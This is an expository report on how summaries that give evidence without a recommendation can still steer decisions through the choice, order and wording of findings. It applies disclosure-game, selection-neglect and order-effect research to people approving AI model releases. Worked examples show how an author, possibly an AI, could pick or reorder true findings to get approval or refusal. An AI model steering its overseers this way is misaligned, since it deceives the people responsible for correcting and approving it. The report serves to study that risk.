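# How evidence-only briefings influence decisions

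## What an evidence-only briefing is and what is claimed about it

An evidence-only briefing summarizes a body of evidence for someone who has to make a decision, without recommending what to decide. Economists, psychologists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers of science have all studied how such briefings influence their readers, mostly without AI in mind. A newer example comes from companies that build AI models, where someone has to approve or refuse a model's release. The evidence on the model's safety is too long for that person to read, so an AI condenses it into two pages that report what the tests found and leave the decision to the human.

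An evidence-only briefing appears to keep the human in charge because it leaves out a recommendation. The contrary claim is that the writer still influences the decision through the choice, order and wording of the findings, and that leaving out the recommendation only makes this influence harder to see.

Refusal is a real option in these decisions. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

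### Who signs off on a model today

OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, sets out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company first runs automated tests for dangerous capabilities and puts the results into a Capabilities Report, together with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership, reads this report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report follows. It covers how severe harm could occur, the measures against each possibility, the remaining risk and the limitations of the information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, with or without the group, and the board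 can reverse it.

The framework dates from April 2025 and is still in use. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In September, the company rated a model "Critical" under the framework for the first time, for its cybersecurity capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the framework's risk categories.

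Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no separate advisory body, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

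Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on a fully evidence-only briefing. OpenAI's advisory group makes explicit recommendations, and Anthropic's experts have to explain in the Risk Report whether the models' benefits justify their risks. OpenAI's Capabilities Report comes closest. It contains results and observations, and the group that reads it draws the conclusion, though someone still has to decide which observations are noteworthy.

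The documents are long enough that anyone might ask for a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is only the public account of the evidence, and its chapter on severe risks starts on page 71. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than sixty pages on a single threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

There is less to report on AI as an author. Anthropic's Risk Report has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so an AI reviewed that assessment, but under the company's policy its human experts do the drafting. In the policy, Anthropic also anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the analytical work behind a risk assessment. It calls for very high standards of evidence at that stage, because the systems might also be able to manipulate the evidence.

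Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), used a tool built on GPT-4o to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility. Specialists who reviewed the chapter found it an acceptable technical first draft, and the team expects such drafts to cut the work by about half. The chapter described the site and summarized the safety case for a hypothetical reactor, so no approval depended on it. Having an AI condense a safety file for the person who signs it would be a small step further.

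### Steering, and how it differs from informing

In this report, the *file* is all the evidence on which a briefing is based. The *author* is the human or AI who writes the briefing, and the *decision-maker* is the person or committee that reads it and approves or refuses. A *recommendation* is an explicit statement of what the decision-maker should decide, such as "do not release this model before the security team has repeated its tests". The sentence "the model resisted 97 of 100 attacks" is not a recommendation, even if it strongly suggests one.

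An author who gives no recommendation still chooses what to present and how. *Selection* is which findings from the file enter the briefing. *Ordering* is the sequence and prominence of those findings. *Framing* is the wording, comparison or interpretation used to present a finding. For example, an author can accurately describe the test with 100 attacks as 97 successes for the safeguards, as 3 successes for the attackers or, if attackers broke the previous model 6 times, as a halving of the failure rate.

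An author *steers* a decision when another accurate briefing of the same file, of the same length, would have led to a different decision. Requiring accuracy excludes lies, which nobody defends, and requiring equal length rules out the reply that a longer briefing would have fixed the problem.

Informing also changes decisions, and there is nothing wrong with that. Suppose a decision-maker plans to approve a model, reads that it helped testers plan a serious attack, and refuses. If every accurate briefing of that length would have led to the same refusal, the author informed the decision without steering it. A briefing informed someone if they would have decided differently after reading nothing. Its author steered them if they would have decided differently after reading a different but equally accurate briefing, and both can be true of the same briefing.

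A briefing can also steer a decision without its author intending it. An author might list the tests in the order the teams ran them and stop at the end of the second page. If the later tests were the worrying ones, leaving them out still sways the decision. This matters in practice when the author is an AI, because it may be very hard to find out whether a model has aims of its own. Anyone with the file can still check for steering by writing other accurate briefings, giving them to comparable readers and seeing whether the decisions differ.

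### The claim and the case against it

The claim, then, is that dropping the recommendation does not remove the author's influence and makes it harder to check. It rests on five premises:

1. A briefing shorter than its file must leave things out.
2. An author can write several accurate briefings of the same file.
3. Some of these briefings lead the same decision-maker to different decisions.
4. None of them is the neutral one, from which the others depart.
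5. Influence through evidence is harder to check than a recommendation.

A short briefing almost inevitably omits things, and different authors can omit different things. Whether this leads to different decisions is open to dispute and depends on the readers. A reader who knew exactly how the author had picked the findings could correct for it. The claim that decisions diverge therefore assumes that readers don't fully correct for the selection, for instance because of *selection neglect*, which means judging from the findings shown as if nothing were missing.

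The claim that no briefing is neutral is a strong one. If a neutral briefing does exist, the remedy for steering is to write that one, and the evidence-only format survives. Stating a recommendation may or may not lead to more checking. A critic can quote a stated recommendation and ask the author to defend it. An *implied recommendation* is the decision to which a briefing's evidence leads its reader although the briefing does not state it. The critic then has no sentence to quote and has to go back to the file to show that anything is wrong. But if everyone accepts a stated recommendation without asking for the reasons, it gets no more checking in practice than an implied one.

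A simple counterargument is that people judge for themselves when they are given no recommendation. The best evidence for this comes from research on what happens when they are given one. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In cockpit simulations, pilots followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false alert followed the alert in the simulator.

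Faulty AI advice also misleads doctors. In a randomised study that Stein describes, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians the biased model's explanations reduced the drop to 9.1 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Across several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6 to 11% of cases.

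An evidence-only briefing gives the decision-maker no recommendation to defer to, so they have to weigh the findings and take responsibility for the result. That responsibility seems to help. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable were less likely to follow bad guidance or to miss what the system had failed to flag. Another argument is that any recommendation presupposes a judgement about how much risk is worth running. The briefing's author may know the tests better than the decision-maker does, but has no special authority on that question. A defender of evidence-only briefings can accept that the choice of findings has some effect, and reply that a reader who does the weighing is in a position to notice a gap and ask about it.

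This is a serious case, but the evidence for it is less direct than it looks. The pilots and clinicians received bad guidance, but nobody compared them with colleagues who received only a summary from the same source. Settling the matter requires experiments that remove the recommendation. Stein's concern also extends to summaries. Once an automated system has framed the likely issue, people may search less widely for other explanations, and reviewers may overlook whatever an AI-written summary did not flag. Stein presents this as a risk to anticipate, since direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is still scarce. The simple thought leaves out that people who judge for themselves still judge only the material they are given.

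### A file with twenty findings

An invented example illustrates the dispute with numbers. A decision-maker has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and, before reading anything, thinks yes and no are equally likely. The file holds 20 findings about the model, 12 reassuring and 8 worrying.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

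Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds it takes one multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that finding if the model is safe enough, divided by the probability of getting it if the model is not. Suppose that testers fail to break the model's safeguards, and that this would happen 80% of the time with a safe enough model and 40% of the time with an unsafe one. The ratio is 2, and the odds that the model is safe enough double. In the example every reassuring finding has a ratio of 2 and every worrying one a ratio of ½. The findings are also independent, in the sense that for a model of given safety, one result gives no clue to the next. That is what allows a reader to multiply all the ratios together:

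1 × 2¹² × (½)⁸ = 4096 / 256 = 16

The full file therefore gives odds of 16 to 1 that the model is safe enough, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

The decision-maker approves a release when the probability that the model is safe enough is above an *approval threshold*, here 90%, so 94% suffices. The threshold reflects the stakes. Suppose a safe release brings a benefit B, an unsafe one brings a harm H, and a refusal brings neither. If the model is safe enough with probability p, approval is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, that is, when the odds of safety, p/(1 − p), exceed H/B. A 90% threshold therefore suits someone who thinks an unsafe release is nine times as bad as a safe one is good.

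A decision-maker who read the whole file would narrowly approve. Each worrying finding cancels one reassuring finding, so only the surplus of four reassuring findings counts. If the decision-maker saw one fewer reassuring finding, the odds would drop to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the same person would refuse. The order of the findings does not change the product, so if order matters in practice, it is because readers do not follow the rule.

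Real files are messier than the invented one. Their findings differ in strength, several tests can share one flaw, and OpenAI asks its advisory group for "holistic judgment" rather than a calculation. The invented file is useful because, unlike with real files, everybody can agree on what a fully informed reader with this threshold would decide. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty findings for a briefing, even without changing their order or wording, and every resulting briefing is accurate.

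## Which findings the briefing includes

Suppose the author has room for ten of the twenty findings, and the decision-maker judges from those ten as if they were the whole file. That is complete selection neglect. For this reader, only the mix of findings matters. Here are four of the possible mixes:

| Reassuring findings | Worrying findings | Odds that the model is safe enough | Probability | Decision at a 90% threshold |
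|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | Approve |
| 6 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | Refuse |
| 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Refuse |
| 2 | 8 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | Refuse |

The full file, at 94%, leads to approval. Of these four briefings, only the first does.

The six-and-four briefing has the same proportions as the file but, surprisingly, produces lower odds. The odds depend only on how many more reassuring findings there are than worrying ones, and halving the file cuts that surplus from four to two. To match the file's odds of 16 to 1, an author would have to show seven reassuring findings and three worrying ones, which exaggerates the reassuring share. Only 60,038 of the 184,756 possible briefings contain seven or more reassuring findings, so an author who chose ten findings at random, without favouring either side, would lead this reader to refuse about two times in three.

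If a reader also knows that the file has 20 findings and that the author kept exactly to its proportions, they can recover the right answer. Six reassuring findings out of ten mean 12 out of 20. The other eight are worrying, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94% again. Knowing only the size of the file is not enough. If the author drew the ten findings at random, the other ten could be any mix of reassuring and worrying, and 80% is the correct conclusion for someone who has seen only the ten in the briefing.

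Readers can correct for a slanted selection rule if they know what it is. For example, an author might always report the worrying findings first and fill any remaining space with reassuring ones. From this file, that author would produce the last briefing in the table, with eight worrying findings and two reassuring ones. A reader who ignores the missing findings would put the probability of safety at 1.5%. A reader who knows the rule would put it at 94%, because a ninth worrying finding would have replaced a reassuring one, so all ten missing findings must be reassuring.

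### Why withholding should not pay

Economists have argued that readers will correct for withheld findings without being prompted, so an author gains nothing by withholding them. Grossman (1981) illustrated the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but may keep quiet or say something vague and true, such as "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

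This is the *unraveling* argument. If buyers treated all silent sellers as average, the seller with the fullest box would lose by staying silent and so would speak up. That would lower the average among the remaining silent sellers, so the seller with the next fullest box would speak up too, and so on down to the seller with the empty box.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data but cannot misreport any. A buyer who can detect withholding assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. In the safety file example, a decision-maker who knows that there are 20 findings and reads 12 reassuring ones assumes that the other eight are worrying. The probability is then 94%, the same as if the author had included them.

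The argument depends on several conditions. The author's statements have to be true and easy to check. The reader has to know what information the author holds and which decision the author favours, and has to reason all the way to the sceptical conclusion. The author also needs room to disclose everything, which a briefing by its nature lacks.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one shown. An author who wanted the model released would therefore report ten of the 12 reassuring findings in the file. A reader who ignored the missing half of the file would put the probability that the model is safe at 99.9%, but one who understood the author's strategy would learn only that the file has at least ten reassuring findings.

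Knowing that at least ten of the 20 results were reassuring is still some evidence that the model is safe enough. If each test has only two possible results, the likelihood ratios of 2 and ½ mean that a safe enough model gets a reassuring result two times in three, and an unsafe model one time in three. The chance of ten or more reassuring results is then 96.2% for a safe enough model and 9.2% for an unsafe one. The ratio gives odds of about 10.5 to 1, or a 91% probability that the model is safe enough. A sceptical reader therefore avoids overconfidence, but doesn't reach the 94% that the whole file supports.

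If the same author had reported eight reassuring findings and two worrying ones, the sceptical reader would have inferred that the file contained no other reassuring findings. The file would then contain 12 worrying findings in all, giving odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of 6%. The trusting reader in the table got 98.5% from the same ten reported findings.

Models of this sort have some experimental support. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested their theory by having informed senders choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

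### When the reader does not know what the author holds

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. According to the unraveling argument, they should disclose it. Dye argued that investors cannot be sure a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

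Withholding unfavorable findings can work even on readers who reason perfectly, as a small game shows. A sender wants a receiver to guess high about a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, but the sender knows the number only half the time. In ten typical rounds, the sender doesn't know the number in five, when it averages 3, and knows it in the other five, when each number comes up once. If senders who know the number is 1 or 2 keep quiet, there are seven silent rounds, in which the numbers add up to 15 + 1 + 2 = 18. The receiver's best guess after silence is therefore 18/7, or about 2.6. Senders do better by reporting a 3 or higher and withholding a 1 or 2, so the low numbers stay hidden even though neither player has made a mistake.

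A decision-maker who finds no result for a particular test in a briefing has the same difficulty, because the test may have gone badly or nobody may have run it. Unraveling is more likely where the developer's own rules require the test, since the reader then knows that a result exists. It is much less likely with the "noteworthy observations" in OpenAI's Capabilities Report, because a reader cannot know how many things the testers noticed.

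An author who wanted to exploit this would include some worrying findings, because ten reassuring findings out of ten would look suspicious. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender whose reader can't check whether data are missing or how much data the sender had. The sender's best strategy is, roughly, to claim a state of affairs that may be better than the truth and support it with data in the pattern that state would produce. In the running example, a safe enough model gets reassuring results about two times in three, so seven reassuring findings and three worrying ones are about what a reader would expect from such a model. An author could assemble that briefing from the actual file, but also from a file with 8 reassuring findings and 12 worrying ones, which supports a probability of only 6% that the model is safe enough.

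A sceptical reader also needs to know which decision the author favours. Grossman's seller obviously wants a high price, but an AI author's preference may be unclear, if it has one. Suppose a reader assumes that the briefing with eight worrying findings was written by someone who wants the model released. The reader would infer that the author had only two reassuring findings to include, and that the file therefore contained 18 worrying ones, when it actually contains eight.

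### How sceptical people are about silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument with a version of this game in which the sender always knows the number. The sender either reports it truthfully or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses it. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If everyone followed the argument to its conclusion, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

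In the working paper, which Jin and colleagues revised in 2018, 324 participants played 45 rounds each in the main sessions. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. Among participants who kept one role and got no feedback, the withheld numbers averaged 1.73 and the receivers' guesses averaged 2.24. Someone who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, so the receivers as a group lowered their guesses only about 60% as much as they should have.

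The shortfall was large enough that a sender who held a 2 did better to say nothing, because receivers guessed 2.24 on average. Senders had a good idea of this, since they estimated the average guess at 2.27. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Receivers also guessed too high in a version with the numbers from 1 to 10, where the withheld numbers averaged 2.62 and the guesses 3.42. Even participants who switched between the two roles, without feedback, guessed 2.28 on average when the withheld numbers averaged 1.80. That gives little reason to hope that people who write briefings will be more wary when they read other people's.

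Receivers guessed more accurately in one set of sessions, where participants got feedback after every round on the actual number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff. By the last 15 rounds, the guesses averaged 1.50 and the withheld numbers 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. General information about senders did not have the same effect. After round 45, the researchers showed participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, but guesses did not improve in the next five rounds. Receivers apparently needed to learn the withheld number soon after each guess, over many rounds.

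People who approve AI models get very little feedback of this kind. Even at one major release a month, a decision-maker would need almost four years to reach 45 decisions. If they refuse a model, nobody learns how it would have behaved in general use. If they approve it and months pass without an incident, the model may have been safe enough or the company may have been lucky, and either way they don't learn which findings the briefing left out. A serious incident might prompt someone to go back to the file, but such incidents are hopefully rare. Jin and colleagues expect disclosure to work well when buyers soon discover a product's quality, as with the crunchiness of cereal, and less well for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which is much closer to the case of AI safety.

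### What people do with evidence they cannot see

In the disclosure game, receivers can easily notice when the sender withholds a number, because they see a blank space where it could have been. A briefing with ten findings has no such gap to show that a finding was left out. An experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* comes a little closer to a briefing by giving the sender two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

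Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people who saw several pieces of evidence but not all of it. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

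In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, with an average of 110. A participant who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the possible values average 70. The best estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who averages only the four visible numbers gets 130.

Enke compared this treatment, called Selected, with another called Control, in which participants saw the same numbers plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one. Both groups had the same information, and only its visibility differed. In the task above, the median estimate was 110 in Control and 120 in Selected. Across all eight tasks, estimates in Control stayed close to the correct ones, while those in Selected moved towards the average of the visible numbers.

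Few participants consistently went halfway, although the median of 120 suggests that people do. In the versions of the experiment with selected numbers, 60% of participants most often made either the full correction or none. Among those who followed one rule reasonably consistently, the share was 87%. Most of Jin and colleagues' individual estimates were similarly near no naivety or complete naivety. On a committee, then, one member may allow for what a selective briefing leaves out while another takes it at face value, and they may not correct each other. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, and most kept their own estimates.

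People seem to neglect the missing numbers even though they could correct for them. When Enke asked participants for the average of numbers drawn only from above 100, or only from below, almost 80% got it right. In another version, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no slant to correct, and many participants still averaged what was on the screen. Enke's explanation is that the missing numbers never come to mind.

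Two further results support him. In one pair of treatments, every missing number was a 70 for anyone who had guessed "above", so correcting for the missing numbers was equally easy in both. One group saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while the other saw four 130s. On a scale from 0 for full correction to 1 for complete neglect, the group with the varied numbers scored 0.2 to 0.3 higher, even though it took longer over the task. The arithmetic seems to have used up the attention people needed to notice that numbers were missing. A page of cybersecurity results is harder to understand than four numbers, so a conscientious reader who works hard at it may have even less attention left for what it omits.

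Enke also tested a one-line hint, added to the instructions and the screen, that asked participants to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown as well. Median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. Feedback did not help. Participants who first completed six tasks and learned the true average after each pair neglected the missing numbers as much as before. They had far less practice than the participants in the disclosure game, and they learned only the right answer, without seeing the numbers behind it. Someone who approves a model and waits to see what happens is in a similar position, with little practice and only the outcome to learn from.

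A reminder about missing findings would be easy to add to a safety briefing, but it might help less than Enke's reminder did. His participants knew how the computer chose which numbers to show, so once they remembered that some were missing, they could roughly estimate them. A decision-maker who remembers that ten findings are missing still has to learn something about them, perhaps from a list of the omissions.

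### From the laboratory to expert review

These tasks differ greatly from approving an AI model. Most of Jin and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and in both experiments people estimated meaningless numbers for small sums of money. An expert reviewer knows what a safety file usually contains and might notice that a standard test is missing. Reviewers can also question the author or open the file, which no participant could do. These advantages should reduce selection neglect, but neither experiment measured by how much.

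Other differences point the opposite way. The participants knew exactly how the selection worked, while the reader of a briefing usually doesn't. Enke deliberately made the correction easy and expects it to be much harder in practice. The experiments may therefore overstate how often people forget the missing evidence and understate how badly they correct for it when they remember.

Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, reviewed the research on politics and found strong laboratory evidence that people struggle to adjust for biased samples, but few if any direct tests of whether this drives beliefs in real political settings. Such tests are difficult because people can be misled in more than one way. Someone who comes to like a party after following a slanted news source may have forgotten about the slant, or may know about it and underestimate it.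 The distinction matters less to anyone worried about steering, because the author has changed the reader's mind in both cases.

The reader in the table, who makes no correction, is an extreme case, however. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes such readers in its model but interprets the experiments more cautiously, as evidence that readers have some scepticism but too little. Having too little can still change a decision. With the six-and-four briefing, a reader who knows that the author kept the file's proportions should double the odds twice, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. A reader who doubles them only once arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, and refuses.

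## The order and wording of the findings

The order of the findings makes no difference to a reader who follows Bayes' rule, but many people do not judge evidence that way. Changing the order or wording of the same facts can change their opinion. An author who has already chosen the ten findings can therefore still influence the decision.

### A model of order effects

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential account of this, the *belief-adjustment model*, in 1992. A reader starts with some degree of belief in a claim, between 0 and 1, and adjusts it after each finding. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the equation:

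Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (sₖ − R)

Here Cₖ₋₁ is the belief before a finding and Cₖ the belief after it. The strength of the finding, sₖ, runs from −1 for the most worrying to 1 for the most reassuring. R is a reference point, which Hogarth and Einhorn set at 0 for judgements about a single claim. The weight, wₖ, equals the current belief, Cₖ₋₁, for a worrying finding and the remaining doubt, 1 − Cₖ₋₁, for a reassuring one. A reassuring finding of strength 0.5 therefore removes half of the reader's doubt, and a worrying one of strength −0.5 removes half of the reader's confidence.

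Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 and reads one finding of each kind, both of strength 0.5:

| Order | After the first finding | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, then worrying | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Worrying, then reassuring | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

Readers give more weight to the last finding, an effect psychologists call *recency*. Good news raises a reader's confidence, which leaves more of it for later bad news to reduce, and the reverse happens when the bad news comes first. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. With Bayesian updating, a reader who started at 0.5 would return to 0.5 after two findings of equal and opposite strength, whichever came first.

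In the model, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the reader believed at the start. Here the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and two findings of strength 0.8 would produce a gap of 0.64. Order makes no difference when all the findings point the same way. For example, removing half of the doubt and then a third of what remains has the same result as removing a third first and then half of what remains.

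Under the rule, a reassuring finding of strength ⅓ takes a reader from 50% to 67%, just as a likelihood ratio of 2 does, and a worrying finding of the same strength takes the reader from 50% to 33%. If the six-and-four briefing presents its four worrying findings first and its six reassuring ones last, the reader ends at 92% and approves. In the reverse order, the reader ends at 19% and refuses. Real readers surely don't swing this far, since under the rule the last four findings remove 80% of whatever confidence the reader had built up. Even so, an author could in principle get either decision from the same ten findings by changing only their order.

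The order of findings can influence a decision even if the author doesn't intend it to. OpenAI's procedure covers dangerous capabilities before safeguards, so a briefing in the same order would tend to end on the more reassuring material.

In the model, early findings can also dominate, an effect called *primacy*. Hogarth and Einhorn expected it when the findings are few and simple and the reader gives a single judgement at the end. Such a reader may start from the first finding and then make one adjustment for all the others. Long series also make primacy more likely, because people respond less to each new finding as they tire or feel they have seen enough. In the worked case, a reader who gives the second finding less than two-thirds of its full weight leans towards the first. At half weight, the reader ends at 0.56 if the reassuring finding comes first and at 0.44 if the worrying one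 does.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to adjust their belief one finding at a time when the findings are complex, even if they have to answer only once. A safety briefing, with technical findings and a single decision, looks more like this case, but not for a reader who stops concentrating halfway down the page.

### Order effects among professionals

In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) tested the model's predictions on 251 experienced auditors, using detailed audit scenarios. In two experiments the evidence was all positive or all negative, and its order made no significant difference. Two more experiments used two or four items of mixed evidence. In one of them, order mattered for auditors who revised their judgement after each item but not for those who judged once at the end. In the other, it mattered for both groups.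 That last result is the most relevant to briefings, because order affected professionals who read mixed evidence about a realistic case and gave one answer.

Training may not remove the recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that the effect persisted among participants who had training to help them understand the task. It was also larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts.

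Studies of doctors and lawyers also find order effects, though not always in the same direction. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes research in which physicians saw both laboratory results and a physical examination, but their diagnoses differed depending on which they saw first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reviews studies on the order of evidence within a legal case, most of which found recency, though some found primacy and others found both.

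The same review describes work by Pennington and Hastie, who found evidence more persuasive in chronological or story order than in random order. So the order of all the findings can matter, not just which ones come first and last. "Testers found a weakness, engineers fixed it, and the next test went well" is a story with an ending, but readers may not see the story if the three facts are scattered over two pages.

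The first finding can also influence readers through their assumptions about the author. Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants, one paid to argue for "longer" and the other for "shorter", each showed one stick. Weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick for "longer", backfired among the two-thirds of participants who had said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest stick. They rated the contestant's claim at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The other participants averaged 50.1.

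This is reasonable, and close to the scepticism of Milgrom's buyer. If the advocate of "longer" can't do better than 6 inches, the other four sticks must be no longer. A decision-maker who believes that the author wants the model released might react the same way to a mildly reassuring test at the top of the page. Barnett and colleagues also found a recency effect, since participants gave the second contestant's stick more weight than the first contestant's once they had seen both.

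The simple version of the belief-adjustment model, with R at 0, cannot produce the backfiring, because any positive finding raises belief. A version in which a finding must exceed a minimum strength, R, to raise belief fits these first judgements much better. If R is 0.2, for example, a reassuring finding of strength 0.1 lowers a reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.45. The effect of a result therefore depends on what the reader compares it with, and an author can supply that comparison through wording.

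### Equivalent wordings and emphasis

People respond differently to a 98% pass rate and a 2% failure rate, although both describe the same result. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, patients, business students and doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read the survival rates for each treatment, and others read the matching death rates. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death around the time of the operation, a risk that radiation did not carry. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those who read survival rates and 44% of those who read death rates, and the wording affected doctors as much as patients.

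The choice between equivalent wordings can carry information, so readers who respond differently to them are not necessarily inconsistent. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that speakers choose between equivalent descriptions partly based on what came before. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A decision-maker who reads "2% failure rate" might reasonably suspect that the author expected fewer failures. If the author had no such expectation and used the phrase only because the testing software reported failures rather than successes, that inference would be sensible but wrong.

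An author can easily correct for the effect of equivalent wordings by printing both numbers. Emphasis on one true aspect of a result is harder to correct, because the reader can't always work out the rest. For example, someone who reads only that a failure rate halved can't tell whether it fell from 6% to 3% or from 60% to 30%. In that case the author has omitted the rates themselves as well as emphasising the change, so selection and framing overlap.

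An author who includes all the facts can still decide which of them seem important. The car-rental company Avis, which sold less than its rival Hertz, advertised that a company in second place tries harder. Customers already knew that Hertz was bigger, but the slogan gave them a reason to see second place as an advantage.

### Interpreting results the reader already knows

The example of the Avis slogan comes from *Using Models to Persuade*, by the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), which studies persuasion by interpretation. The persuader in the paper can't hide or alter data. He can only propose a "model", an account of how the data relate to what the reader wants to know. The reader compares the accounts on offer and adopts the one that makes the known data most probable.

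In the working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and before seeing the record considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the example, the true success rate is the same for all the startups. An investor who assumes this would put the sixth startup's chance of success, after three successes in five attempts, at (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%.

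The entrepreneur proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. Three successes in three attempts give an estimated chance of success of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. This exact sequence of failures and successes had a probability of 1.7% if the success rate was constant, and 8.3% if it changed after the second startup. The investor adopts the entrepreneur's false account because it fits the record five times as well.

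The explanation fits so well because the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the results. The change could have come after any of the first four startups. Averaged over those four possibilities, the probability of the sequence is 3.8%, only 2.3 times as high as with a constant rate. An investor who believed beforehand that such changes happen in one record out of five should still consider a constant rate more likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that readers do not make this correction. They point out that even social scientists find it hard to allow for explanations devised after looking at the data.

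In a safety briefing, for example, the author might report five rounds of testing in which testers broke a model's safeguards in the first two, then add that the safeguards have held in every round since the March update. If the update fixed the weakness, the early failures matter much less and the reader should be more confident in the safeguards. If the testers were just less lucky after March, the reader should count all five rounds. The added sentence is true in both cases, and the five results alone don't show which explanation is right.

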